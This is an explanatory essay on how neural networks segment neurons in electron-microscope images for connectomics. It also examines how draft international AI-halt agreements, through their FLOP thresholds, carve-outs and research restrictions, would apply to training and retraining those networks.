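# Training deep-learning segmentation models for connectomics during a halt on AI development

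## Reconstructing neurons from electron-microscope images

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps how neurons connect. The map, called a connectome, shows the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses, the contact points where one neuron signals to another. Most large connectomes come from volume electron microscopy (volume EM), in which a microscope images the tissue in layers a few nanometres to a few tens of nanometres thick and software stacks the layers into a 3D image. In the early decades, people traced the neurons by hand. Neural networks now do most of the tracing, and people correct the mistakes.

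Training these networks became a policy question because of brain emulation, the proposal to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists several motives for attempting it, including the hope that AI with a human-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons recalls entering the field mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but is less sure of that reasoning now that AI is moving so fast. Some people want a halt, an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general AI, partly to give emulation time to mature. Schons does not call for one. Emulation needs connectomes, connectomes need tracing networks, and these networks often have to be trained afresh for a new kind of tissue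 or a new microscope. A halt that stopped all training would therefore also stop this work towards emulation.

### From tissue to image

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes every step of mapping the central nervous system of one male fruit fly. The team, led from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, first fixed the tissue chemically to hold the cell structures in place and stained it so that membranes would stand out under an electron beam. They then examined 44 specimens in detail with X-ray scans and kept the best.

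A whole fly nervous system is too big for this kind of microscope to image in one block, so the team cut it with a heated knife into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Seven microscopes imaged the slabs over 13 months. In each microscope, an electron beam scanned the exposed face of the slab, an ion beam milled away about 8 nanometres, and the electron beam scanned the new face. The process destroys the tissue and leaves an image of 160 trillion voxels (3D pixels), each a cube 8 nanometres on a side.

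Other projects cut the whole sample into physical slices. The images behind FlyWire, the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, have voxels of 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, ten times as deep as they are wide. This depth makes tracing harder, because a thin fibre can shift a long way between slices. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* that the coarse depth and frequent artefacts once made such images hard to align and trace, but that better software has since removed this disadvantage.

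Alignment means fitting the images together so that every fibre continues smoothly from one to the next. The worst joint in the male fly was the neck. The team had sliced the brain in one direction and the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord) at right angles to that, and the two faces of the neck cut still differed by about 25 degrees. Software bent the images near the joint until the two sides met. It left the rest of the brain unchanged, because people had already begun correcting neurons there.

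### From image to wiring diagram

Segmentation assigns each voxel to the cell it belongs to, and a segmentation network is a neural network trained to do this. Most of these networks use one of two designs. A flood-filling network starts from one point inside a cell and spreads outward through that cell's voxels. A boundary-predicting network marks the membranes between cells, and separate software then fills in the spaces between the membranes.

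Both designs first produce many small fragments. Agglomeration then joins these into larger segments, each of which should be a whole neuron. For the male fly, this step included some hand-written rules, such as a ban on joining fibres in the same nerve bundle, where neighbours run side by side and are easily joined by mistake.

Mistakes at these stages come in two kinds. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons into one. Merge errors are more harmful because they add false routes to the map. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that the median neuron lying wholly within the fly brain has 11 input partners and 13 output partners, counting only connections of at least five synapses. Such a neuron links its inputs to its outputs by 11 × 13 = 143 two-step routes, so two of them have 286. If the two touch at a single spot and the segmentation network misses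 the membrane there, the map shows one neuron with 22 inputs and 26 outputs, assuming they share no partners. That makes 572 routes, half of which do not exist in the animal. If one neuron carried signals from the eye and the other carried signals to a leg muscle, the map would show a false reflex pathway between them.

When a split separates a twig from its neuron, the twig's synapses are left out of the wiring diagram. Splits do not create false connections.

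Separate networks find the synapses. Berg and colleagues used one network for the sending side of each synapse and another for the receiving side, and detected 46 million sending sites linked to 312 million receiving sites. In the areas they checked, about 82 per cent of the detections were real, and the networks found about 81 per cent of the actual synapses.

The next step is proofreading, in which people or software find and correct split and merge errors. The 29 proofreaders of the male fly first attached stray cell bodies to their fibres, then cut apart the large false merges, and only then joined fragments, because joining a fragment to a merged neuron would have compounded the error. The work took an estimated 44 person-years. Software did a small share of it. A model trained on the proofreaders' decisions made about 200,000 further joins, with an estimated error rate of 3 per cent.

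A "complete" map can still lack many connections. The male fly map includes essentially every traceable neuron, but only 40.1 per cent of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. The rest involve at least one of the 84.6 million loose fragments still in the dataset. FlyWire is similar, with 44.7 per cent of receiving sites attached to a proofread neuron. Both maps remain useful because strong connections consist of many synapses and can be detected even if some are missing. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that FlyWire captures nearly all connections of more than nine synapses. Weak connections are more likely to be missed, and whether an emulation could do without them is unknown.

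### Training, inference and FLOP

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. Inference applies the trained network to new data without changing the parameters.

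Ground truth consists of image volumes labelled by experts, and it is used both to train networks and to test them. Experts rarely label every voxel by hand. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, for instance, the researchers ran a network on a small block of mouse hippocampus, corrected its split and merge errors, and repeated these steps until the labels were good enough to serve as ground truth.

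Work on the male fly shows why a laboratory keeps training networks after its first good one. To test their synapse detectors, Berg and colleagues labelled cubes of tissue from 81 regions of the nervous system. The detectors missed many synapses in the lamina, an outer part of the visual system, where some synapses have a shape that the original training examples barely covered. The team used the labelled lamina cubes to train another detector for that region alone. For the same animal, they also trained a network to tell muscle from nerve cord and another to predict which chemical each synapse releases. A single specimen therefore needed several new networks, and a licence that covered only neuron segmentation would have excluded most of them.

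Researchers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). (The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) Draft halt agreements set their limits on training in FLOP. The network that predicts synaptic chemicals trained on 100,000 batches of 32 cubes, or 3.2 million cubes, each 640 nanometres on a side. If each cube took 10^11 FLOP, a round number assumed for illustration, the whole run would take 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

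Inference can easily take more computing than training. The male fly's 160 trillion voxels would fill about 310 million cubes of that size, roughly a hundred times as many as the chemical-predicting network processed in training. A segmentation network must examine every voxel, so the computing it needs for inference grows in proportion to the tissue, however modest its training was.

### Four reconstructions and their networks

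FlyWire began with 21 million images of a female fly's brain from the laboratory of Davi Bock, who was then at Janelia. According to FlyWire, the Princeton laboratories of Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung re-aligned the images, segmented the cells and opened the result to hundreds of proofreaders, including citizen scientists. Janelia led the male fly project, Cambridge did much of the annotation, and Google Research did the segmentation.

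The other two large reconstructions are pieces of mammalian cortex. H01 is about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex that surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. People often overstate the number of neurons by quoting the cell count, but supporting cells called glia outnumber neurons two to one, so at most about 19,000 of the cells are neurons. MICrONS, a programme funded by the US intelligence community's research agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), mapped a similar volume of mouse visual cortex. Its researchers had first recorded the activity of neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. This makes the reconstruction unusually valuable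 for emulation because it links structure to function in one animal.

| Reconstruction | Tissue and size | Neurons | Published | Segmentation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H01 | Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | At most about 19,000 | May 2024 | Flood-filling |
| FlyWire | Whole brain of a female fly, 0.0175 mm³ of synapse-rich tissue | 139,255 | October 2024 | Boundary-predicting |
| MICrONS | Mouse visual cortex, 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm | About 60,000 excitatory neurons; other types extra | April 2025 | Boundary-predicting |
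| Male fly | Whole central nervous system, 0.054 mm³ of tissue | 166,691 | Preprint October 2025, journal September 2026 | Flood-filling |

People often mix up the last column, partly because two automatic segmentations exist of the images that FlyWire uses. Google released one in 2019, made with flood-filling networks. Princeton made the other with boundary-predicting networks, and FlyWire's proofreaders worked on that one. Dorkenwald and colleagues state this choice explicitly, and say boundary prediction is the older approach and needs less computation. The terminology adds to the confusion. Both designs are convolutional networks (networks that slide the same small filters across an image), so the statement in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* that convolutional networks segmented MICrONS does not identify the design. The Princeton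 group that segmented FlyWire also segmented MICrONS, using boundary prediction. For H01, Google Research's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* describes a flood-filling pipeline running on thousands of Google's AI chips.

The reconstructions in the table also differ in how thoroughly people have proofread them. At H01's first release, people had proofread roughly one hundred of its cells, compared with essentially every neuron in the two flies. Neither mammalian volume is a connectome in the sense of a complete brain, because any block of cortex this size cuts off the long fibres that enter and leave it.

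### The field in late 2026

Among adult animals, only very small ones have finished whole-brain connectomes so far. The male fly paper appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call its map the largest of any brain so far by number of neurons. They credit it with 125 million synaptic connections, which matches the 40.1 per cent of detected connections that have both ends on proofread neurons. A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons, had appeared in *Nature* that June, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). The larval zebrafish, a vertebrate small enough to image whole, is next. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that several zebrafish brains had been completely segmented and were being proofread, and a year later Januszewski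 and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming.

No whole mouse brain appears to be under reconstruction. The NIH has begun a project to reconstruct one, as Dorkenwald and colleagues wrote in 2024, but its grants pay for a test of feasibility. According to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), Harvard will use its share to image 10 cubic millimetres, one-fiftieth of a mouse brain. *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*, from the Allen Institute, gives the same volume for the institute's own electron-microscopy project, under a grant that NIH lists as running to August 2028. Google also describes mapping only a portion of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of an entire human brain impossible because of the volume of data.

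Two developments would increase the number of networks that laboratories want to train, even if nobody attempts a whole mouse soon. One is expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve its synapses. Schons regards it as one of the breakthroughs that put a mouse connectome within reach, but its images look unlike electron micrographs, and the hippocampus researchers mentioned above had to train flood-filling networks specifically on them. The other is a move towards smaller, comparative projects. In The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock, whose images started FlyWire, described plans for a pipeline of such projects for researchers who lack the equipment. Each new species or tissue may look different enough to need its own ground truth and at least some retraining, as the lamina did within a single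 fly.

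## What draft halt agreements allow

How much of this retraining a halt would allow depends on the wording of the agreement, and so far only drafts exist. The most detailed one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to prevent the early creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the draft article by article, with notes that explain the choices behind it. An earlier version is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

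Neither version has a rule for segmentation networks, so how a clause would apply to one has to be inferred from its general wording. None of the drafters has endorsed such a reading.

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China would set policy. A technical body led by a Director-General would run the system day to day.

### Whether a segmentation network counts as AI

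The MIRI draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. The definition includes systems that improve with experience, so it covers a segmentation network, which learns from labelled volumes. Scher and colleagues adapted the definition from a US Senate bill on whistleblowers and concede in their notes that it may be too broad. They would like a refined version to exclude "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition".

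Segmentation is close to image recognition, but a lab could not rely on this remark because it appears in the commentary and lacks the force of treaty text. The drafters also had a reason to keep the definition broad, because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for routes to superintelligence that the ban didn't cover.

An exemption for all image recognition could also cover more than a regulator intends, including general vision models such as Segment Anything, which are trained on large collections of everyday images and meant for many tasks. An exempt lab would still have to follow the hardware rules, because the draft requires any large cluster of AI chips to be in a monitored facility, whatever the chips are used for.

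### Training and retraining

A prudent lab would assume that the agreement covers its networks. Article IV sorts training runs by FLOP. Below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a network without approval or oversight. From there up to the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the lab's government must report the run in advance and provide all the code, access to all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned.

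Sixteen Nvidia H100s, common high-end AI chips, would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. Training the male fly's chemical-predicting network, assumed earlier to take 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP, would use about one thirty-thousandth of the free allowance.

Scher and colleagues set the Strict Threshold slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict this reliably before training, so they used training compute as a proxy. The proxy suits language models better than segmentation networks, because extra compute may improve a language model in many subjects at once but can at most make a segmentation network better at labelling voxels.

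How the draft counts operations could matter to a lab near a threshold. It uses the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision (16 binary digits for each number), whichever is higher. It gives no rate for converting other precisions, but its measure of chip capacity is proportional to the number of bits. On that basis, one 32-bit operation would count as two, so a run of 6 × 10^21 operations at 32 bits would count as 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval.

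The definition of a training run also includes large-scale searches for the best settings, so a lab that trains a hundred trial versions of a network should add their FLOP together. It is unclear whether networks for different tissues would count as one run or several. Inference does not count, however much computing it takes.

The draft sets a lower limit for post-training, banning runs above 10^23 FLOP. It defines post-training as any training that follows a model's initial training, plus all training of models that existed before the agreement. The limit is aimed at the 50 to 100 models that had each been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these openly, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large modifications.

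The clause nevertheless applies to a segmentation lab that adapts a 2025 network to zebrafish tissue. The lab could use up to 10^22 FLOP without approval and up to 10^23 with it. The draft would bar a larger run, even though a lab could still get approval to train a new network from scratch with the same amount of computing. The cap counts only the new run, so a lab would not need approval to adapt a general vision model that someone else had trained at great expense to neurons, provided the adaptation stayed below 10^22 FLOP.

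The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has the same three numbers as the MIRI draft but an easier approval process. Under Article IV, a lab may proceed if the international authority has not replied within 30 days. The authority can extend this period as often as it likes, though governments may appeal against excessive delay. The MIRI draft has no such deadline, so either of the two governments could block a retraining run by not signing the form.

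All the thresholds could also fall. Scher and colleagues describe them as best guesses, and would let the Director-General change them immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. The main reason to lower them would be better algorithms, which have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued despite the halt, and the Monitored Threshold were lowered to match, it would fall from 10^22 FLOP to about 4 × 10^19 in five years. That is still over a hundred times the figure assumed for the chemical-predicting network, but the opening allowance may not last through a long project.

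### Carve-outs for named activities

Article IV of the MIRI draft also lets the technical body authorise carve-outs, which are exemptions for named kinds of activity. It lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and can permit larger runs under supervision.

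Connectomics is not on the list. A lab working on human tissue, such as the epilepsy patient's cortex in H01, might argue that its network is medical technology, but the argument would be weak and would not help a lab that studies flies. The open-ended category fits better, but the draft gives no criteria for it, so whoever wrote a carve-out for segmentation would have to set the limits on size, data and outputs.

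In the MIRI draft, the technical body grants a carve-out, and any member of the Executive Council can veto it. The book's version of the treaty requires a two-thirds vote of the council to approve one.

The carve-out clause also mentions only the Strict Threshold, not the lower cap on post-training. If a lab with a carve-out wanted to retrain an old network with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the carve-out clause would presume approval because the run is below the Strict Threshold of 10^24, but the post-training cap of 10^23 would forbid it. A carve-out for segmentation should specify which provision prevails, because much of the work in this field is retraining.

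### Two versions of Article VIII

A lab can stay far below every FLOP threshold and still break the agreement, because Article VIII also restricts research. The two versions differ most in these research restrictions.

*Article VIII* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, the most capable general systems, if the improvements would raise model capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. *Article II*'s definition of these methods includes architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters), the selection and generation of training data, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms. Segmentation networks depend on the same kinds of methods, and the treaty makes no exception for research on a specific application.

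The MIRI draft restricts only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Its restrictions on training methods cover general-purpose systems, and improvements that would significantly raise their capabilities or dramatically cut the computing they need. Application-specific research that does not advance general cognitive capabilities is "permitted and encouraged". Article II still contains the broad definition of frontier methods, but Article VIII no longer relies on it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists scientific discovery among the narrow applications that Article VIII explicitly permits, and connectomics fits that description well.

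Both the book's treaty and the MIRI draft would allow a segmentation lab to train an existing flood-filling network on a new species, because this improves no method. If the lab found a way to train with half as many labelled volumes, the book's treaty could restrict the work as a gain in efficiency, but the MIRI draft would allow it unless the method also greatly improved general-purpose AI. The book's treaty would also restrict developing a training procedure for ordinary desktop computers, because it explicitly covers training methods optimised for consumer hardware. The MIRI draft restricts decentralised training only where it would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and otherwise targets methods designed to evade the thresholds.

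The protection in the MIRI draft depends on a technique's effects as well as its purpose. A technique invented for electron micrographs would lose that protection if it worked equally well for language models. The notes are stricter than the article. In them, Scher and colleagues write that the ban must cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train, and a segmentation network is an AI under their definition. A cautious official could cite that sentence against the second project.

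Misjudging the boundary of restricted research would have serious consequences. The technical body would class such research as either Controlled, which requires monitoring, or Banned, and the ban extends to funding, teaching, hosting and publishing the work. The division in charge of research controls must answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies, so a lab with a new method could ask for a ruling before starting.

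### MIRI's later work on the boundary

MIRI has not refined this boundary since. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the draft under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. The MIRI governance team's publication list, which runs to September 2026, includes no paper devoted to redrawing Article VIII. The closest is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with research restrictions. It leaves open which research they should restrict, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers also notes.

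One of the study's mechanisms, a code review for training runs on monitored chips, still sets a useful standard. It would allow any algorithm that was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, so even a completely new segmentation method could be allowed as irrelevant.

Scher also gives a reason to keep research rules separate from FLOP limits. About half of the innovations behind the leading language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. That is a tenth of what anyone may use without permission under the MIRI draft. A small training run is therefore poor evidence that the research behind it is harmless. A segmentation lab that needs no approval under Article IV may still need a ruling under Article VIII.

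Scher proposes closer monitoring for "high-risk" organisations, including those with the expertise and resources to do restricted research. Google Research, which segmented both H01 and the male fly, could easily qualify because it belongs to a company that builds frontier models, though a university anatomy department probably would not.

Readers of the MIRI draft have suggested more precise tests for whether research is narrow. One would require researchers to declare a specific task, which a segmentation lab could do in a sentence. Another would ban any system that still works well when applied to a different field. Segmentation might fail this second test, because a network design that finds the membranes around neurons might also, after retraining, find the outlines of organs in hospital scans. Being useful for these two narrow tasks would still leave the design far from general intelligence.

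### Whether connectomes themselves advance AI

In the notes to Article VIII, Scher and colleagues say the agreement should be able to restrict approaches to AI other than machine learning if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Their examples are connectomics, brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, which works by explicit rules and symbols). The draft therefore appears to permit connectomics as scientific discovery but keeps open the option of restricting it as a route to superintelligence.

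The second concern is that the connectome might help someone build a more capable AI, even if the network that traced it can do nothing except trace neurons and meets every limit on size, data and architecture. If the technical body classed connectomics as Banned research, the prohibition on assisting such research would probably cover the tracing networks. The book's treaty goes further and restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. That restriction would probably not apply to tracing neurons, since the tracing is itself machine learning and a map is not an AI, but it might apply to a team that tried to run an emulation based on the map.

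People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how serious this risk is. Those who favour connectomics believe that the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, and that anyone who understood these could soon build superhuman AI. They believe the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion. Understanding those drives, they think, would help designers give an AI good motives but would do little to make it more capable.

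They expect connectomes to help mainly with the drives. The detailed wiring of the cortex is largely a product of learning, like the parameters of a trained network, so it reveals more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns. Much of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem is itself the mechanism behind the drives, spread over perhaps a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions. Laboratories characterise roughly ten of these groups a year, a rate at which studying them all would take centuries. Connectomes could show researchers which groups to study first.

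The argument is strongest for a single map of one adult brain. It is weaker for a series of maps, because comparing animals of different ages or with different experience could show how learning changes the wiring, which would be evidence about the learning algorithm. Laboratories are now planning comparative projects that could produce such series. The argument is also based on the hypothalamus and brainstem, so it applies less well to H01 and MICrONS, which both come from the cortex. Supporters reply that thousands of smaller studies have already described the cortex's cell types and local circuits, so a bigger map would add little. This is plausible for the general layout of the cortex, but less convincing for MICrONS, which pairs the wiring with recorded activity.

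The opposing argument concerns research aimed at whole-brain emulation. Such a programme would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of one neuron, or of a patch of cortex that a programmer could copy many times. AI developers could use these long before anyone had emulated a person, and keeping everything secret until the end would be very difficult in a project lasting many years. On this argument, a programme that solves between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem does harm, and only one that solves nearly all of it brings the intended benefit. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, which could make the result more capable without making it more human.

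If this is right, a successful emulation programme must have had dangerous knowledge at some point, but that knowledge need not have come from the connectome. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades and still struggle to build a working emulation from it, which suggests that wiring alone reveals little about how a nervous system computes. Even opponents of emulation research concede, without much confidence, that connectomics might do more good than harm if nobody used it to work out the brain's learning algorithms.

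A halt strengthens their objection in one respect. While AI is advancing quickly by other means, a hint from neuroscience may make little difference. But once an agreement limits computing, the greatest threat to the agreement is an algorithm that needs far less computing or data. Scher and colleagues cite humans as evidence that such algorithms exist, because people learn from much less data than current AI systems do.

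Overall, the evidence supports treating neuron tracing as low-risk and attempts to extract a learning algorithm from cortex maps as a separate, riskier activity. The condition in MIRI's note is compatible with this, since it would restrict connectomics only if the research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Someone judging a licence application would need to know both how the segmentation network works and what the applicant intends to do with the finished map.

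### Other halt proposals

Most other proposals rely on computing thresholds and contain little about narrow AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets a Danger Threshold at 10^21 FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between the two must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. The treaty prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above the upper threshold.

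This treaty counts 32-bit operations. If each counts as two 16-bit operations, regulation begins at 2 × 10^21 FLOP by MIRI's measure, or one-fifth of MIRI's threshold. The treaty defines AI to include any system that learns from data sets, which covers segmentation networks, and it makes no exception for narrow models. However, Miotti proposes no general ban on research into algorithms and would instead lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. A lab could therefore develop new segmentation methods freely as long as its training runs stayed small. National regulators would set the safeguards for larger runs, and could write a set specifically for segmentation.

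*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several looser proposals for advanced general-purpose AI. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty starts regulation at 10^23 FLOP, reserves development above that level for a joint international laboratory, and prohibits it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest regulation from 10^24 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI uses 10^25 FLOP, together with the number of parameters and whether developers expect the model to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

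PauseAI's capability criterion would suit segmentation networks, which cannot hold a conversation or write a program at any size. But PauseAI notes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the criterion may be hard to enforce. According to Scholefield and colleagues, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* seems to present the amount and quality of training data as a promising additional measure, and leaves the details to future work. A rule based on training data could also help a segmentation lab, because an inspector can check whether a training set contains anything besides images of tissue.

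The table applies each proposal to a new segmentation network. "Licensable" means that the network needs approval or must meet special safeguards.

| Proposal | Rule | New segmentation network |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, training from scratch | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Free to 10^22, licensable to 10^24, barred above that without a carve-out |
| MIRI draft, retraining | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^23 | Free to 10^22, licensable to 10^23, barred above that; effect of a carve-out unclear |
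| MIRI draft, research | Restricts advances towards superintelligence and threats to verification | Free if the method is specific to the application; connectomics itself could face later restrictions |
| Book's treaty, training | Same FLOP limits; 30 days' silence counts as approval | Same as the MIRI draft, with an easier route to approval |
| Book's treaty, research | Restricts improvements to frontier methods, with no exemption for applications | Free with existing methods; new methods may be licensable or barred |
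| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Safeguards above 10^21 FLOP, ban above 10^24, counted at 32 bits | Free to 10^21 unless national rules apply, licensable to 10^24, barred above that |
| Bilge's draft treaty | Joint laboratory only above 10^23 FLOP, ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | Free to 10^23, barred above that outside the joint laboratory |
| Trager and colleagues | Regulation above 10^24 FLOP | Free to 10^24, licensable above that |
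| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, with parameter and capability criteria | Free to 10^25; above that, depends on how the criteria combine |

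## How the segmentation networks work

Under any of these proposals, a licence would have to say what kind of network it permits. The main choice is between flood-filling and boundary prediction. *NeuroMamba* (Jiang, Lu et al., 2026) calls boundary prediction the predominant approach, but a licence that permitted only boundary prediction would have excluded the flood-filling networks used for H01 and the male fly.

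Both designs are stacks of convolutional layers. Each layer applies small filters, usually 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, and produces a set of new 3D images called feature maps. The numbers in the filters make up most of the network's parameters. Each layer applies the same filters at every position, so a network needs no more parameters to segment a whole brain than to segment a test cube, and a cap on parameters would not limit how much tissue a laboratory could segment.

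### Flood-filling networks

Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues introduced this design at Google in *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016). The network works on a small box of tissue, its field of view, which measured 33 × 33 × 17 voxels in their version. The images came from the brain of a zebra finch, a songbird, with voxels of 10 × 10 × 20 nanometres, so the box was about a third of a micrometre on each side.

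For each voxel in the box, the network receives the brightness of the micrograph and the current mask value, which is an estimate of the probability that the voxel belongs to the cell being traced. It outputs an updated mask for the same box. Several cells usually pass through a box, and the mask indicates which one is being traced. The mask also carries forward the results of earlier steps, because the network itself stores nothing from one box to the next.

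Each trace starts from a seed. Software runs an edge filter over the image and picks seeds as far as possible from anything that looks like a boundary. It sets the mask to 0.95 at the seed and 0.05 everywhere else, and the network makes its first prediction. The software copies the result onto a canvas covering the whole volume and then selects where to move the box.

The box moves by a fixed rule. The software checks six small planes around the centre of the box, 8 voxels away in x and y and 4 voxels away in z. On each plane it finds the voxel with the highest mask value. If that value is at least 0.9, the software adds the voxel to a queue of future box centres, unless the box has already been there. The trace ends when the queue is empty.

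In this example, a straight neurite (a branch of a neuron) runs along the x axis and is 10 voxels wide and 6 deep. The seed is at x = 100, and the mask values are invented for illustration.

| Move | Centre of box | Box covers | Highest mask values on new planes along x | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84 to 116 | 0.96 at x = 92; 0.93 at x = 108 | 92, 108 |
| 2 | 92 | 76 to 108 | 0.95 at x = 84 | 108, 84 |
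| 3 | 108 | 92 to 124 | 0.40 at x = 116 | 84 |
| 4 | 84 | 68 to 100 | 0.94 at x = 76 | 76 |

The planes above, below and to the sides lie outside the neurite, where the mask stays near 0.05, so the box can only move lengthwise. At x = 116 a smudge of stain obscures the tissue and the mask value is below 0.9, so the trace stops on that side but continues on the other. If the neurite continues past the smudge, a later seed will trace the rest as a separate segment, which is a split error.

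Another fixed rule makes such a stop hard to undo. After a voxel's first update, if its value is below 0.5, later passes can lower it but not raise it. Januszewski and colleagues added this rule to reduce merge errors, though it increases splits. When the queue is empty, the software gives all voxels that reached 0.9 the same ID number and moves to the next seed.

This method takes a lot of computing. Each move covers about 80 nanometres, so following a straight millimetre of axon along one axis takes about 12,500 passes. Neighbouring boxes overlap, and two or three cells typically share a box, so the network processes the same tissue many times. In one test, Januszewski and colleagues needed 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP to segment a volume that a boundary-predicting network could process with 1.4 × 10^14, about a thirtieth as much.

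Training follows the same procedure inside blocks of 49 × 49 × 25 voxels, which leave room for one step in every direction. After each move, software compares the mask with the ground truth and adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures the error. For a voxel with predicted value v and target m, the loss is

−m log v − (1 − m) log(1 − v),

summed over the 18,513 voxels in the box. The target is 0.95 for voxels of the chosen cell and 0.05 for the rest. If a voxel belongs to the cell, predicting 0.9 costs about 0.2 and predicting 0.1 costs about 2.2. A false merge spills the mask into a neighbouring cell and gets many voxels wrong at once, so the loss penalises it heavily. Januszewski and colleagues also showed the network extra examples in which the cell fills only a sliver of the block, because thin axons would otherwise have had little influence on training.

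### Consensus and agglomeration

Later flood-filling pipelines run the network more than once. In a step called oversegmentation consensus, software compares two segmentations and keeps voxels together only if both put them together. Suppose one run joins fragments A, B and C, while another joins A to B and C to D. The consensus joins A to B and leaves C and D as two separate fragments. This removes any merge error that appears in only one run, but creates more splits.

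Agglomeration then repairs the splits. Software takes two neighbouring segments, restarts the network from a seed in each, and joins them if the traces grow into each other. This step runs the trained network again, so it adds to the computation needed for inference.

*An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes a project that used both steps. Where the images were poor, its researchers also switched to a different checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved at another point in training. Januszewski and colleagues had saved a checkpoint every hour and found that accuracy varied considerably from one to the next. A laboratory's network may therefore be several sets of parameters from one training run, and a licence should specify whether it covers all of them.

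### Affinities

A boundary-predicting network takes only the micrograph as input and outputs affinities. *SimCP-NS* defines these as three values for each voxel, which are the probabilities that it belongs to the same neuron as the next voxel along the depth, height and width of the volume. Affinities should be close to 1 inside a cell and close to 0 across a membrane.

Labelling each voxel as either membrane or cell interior fails when the slices are thick, as Funke, Tschopp and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Deep Structured Learning Approach Towards Automating Connectome Reconstruction*. A voxel may lie inside one cell while the voxels directly above and below it lie inside two others, with the membranes hidden between slices. Labelling the voxel as interior would merge all three cells, and labelling it as membrane would cut a hole in its own cell. With affinities, the network can separate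 the voxel from those above and below but keep it joined to its neighbours in the same slice.

The usual architecture is a 3D U-Net, which image generators later adopted. One half of the network repeatedly lowers the resolution, so the same small filters cover more and more tissue. The other half restores the resolution, and direct connections between the halves carry over fine detail that would otherwise be lost.

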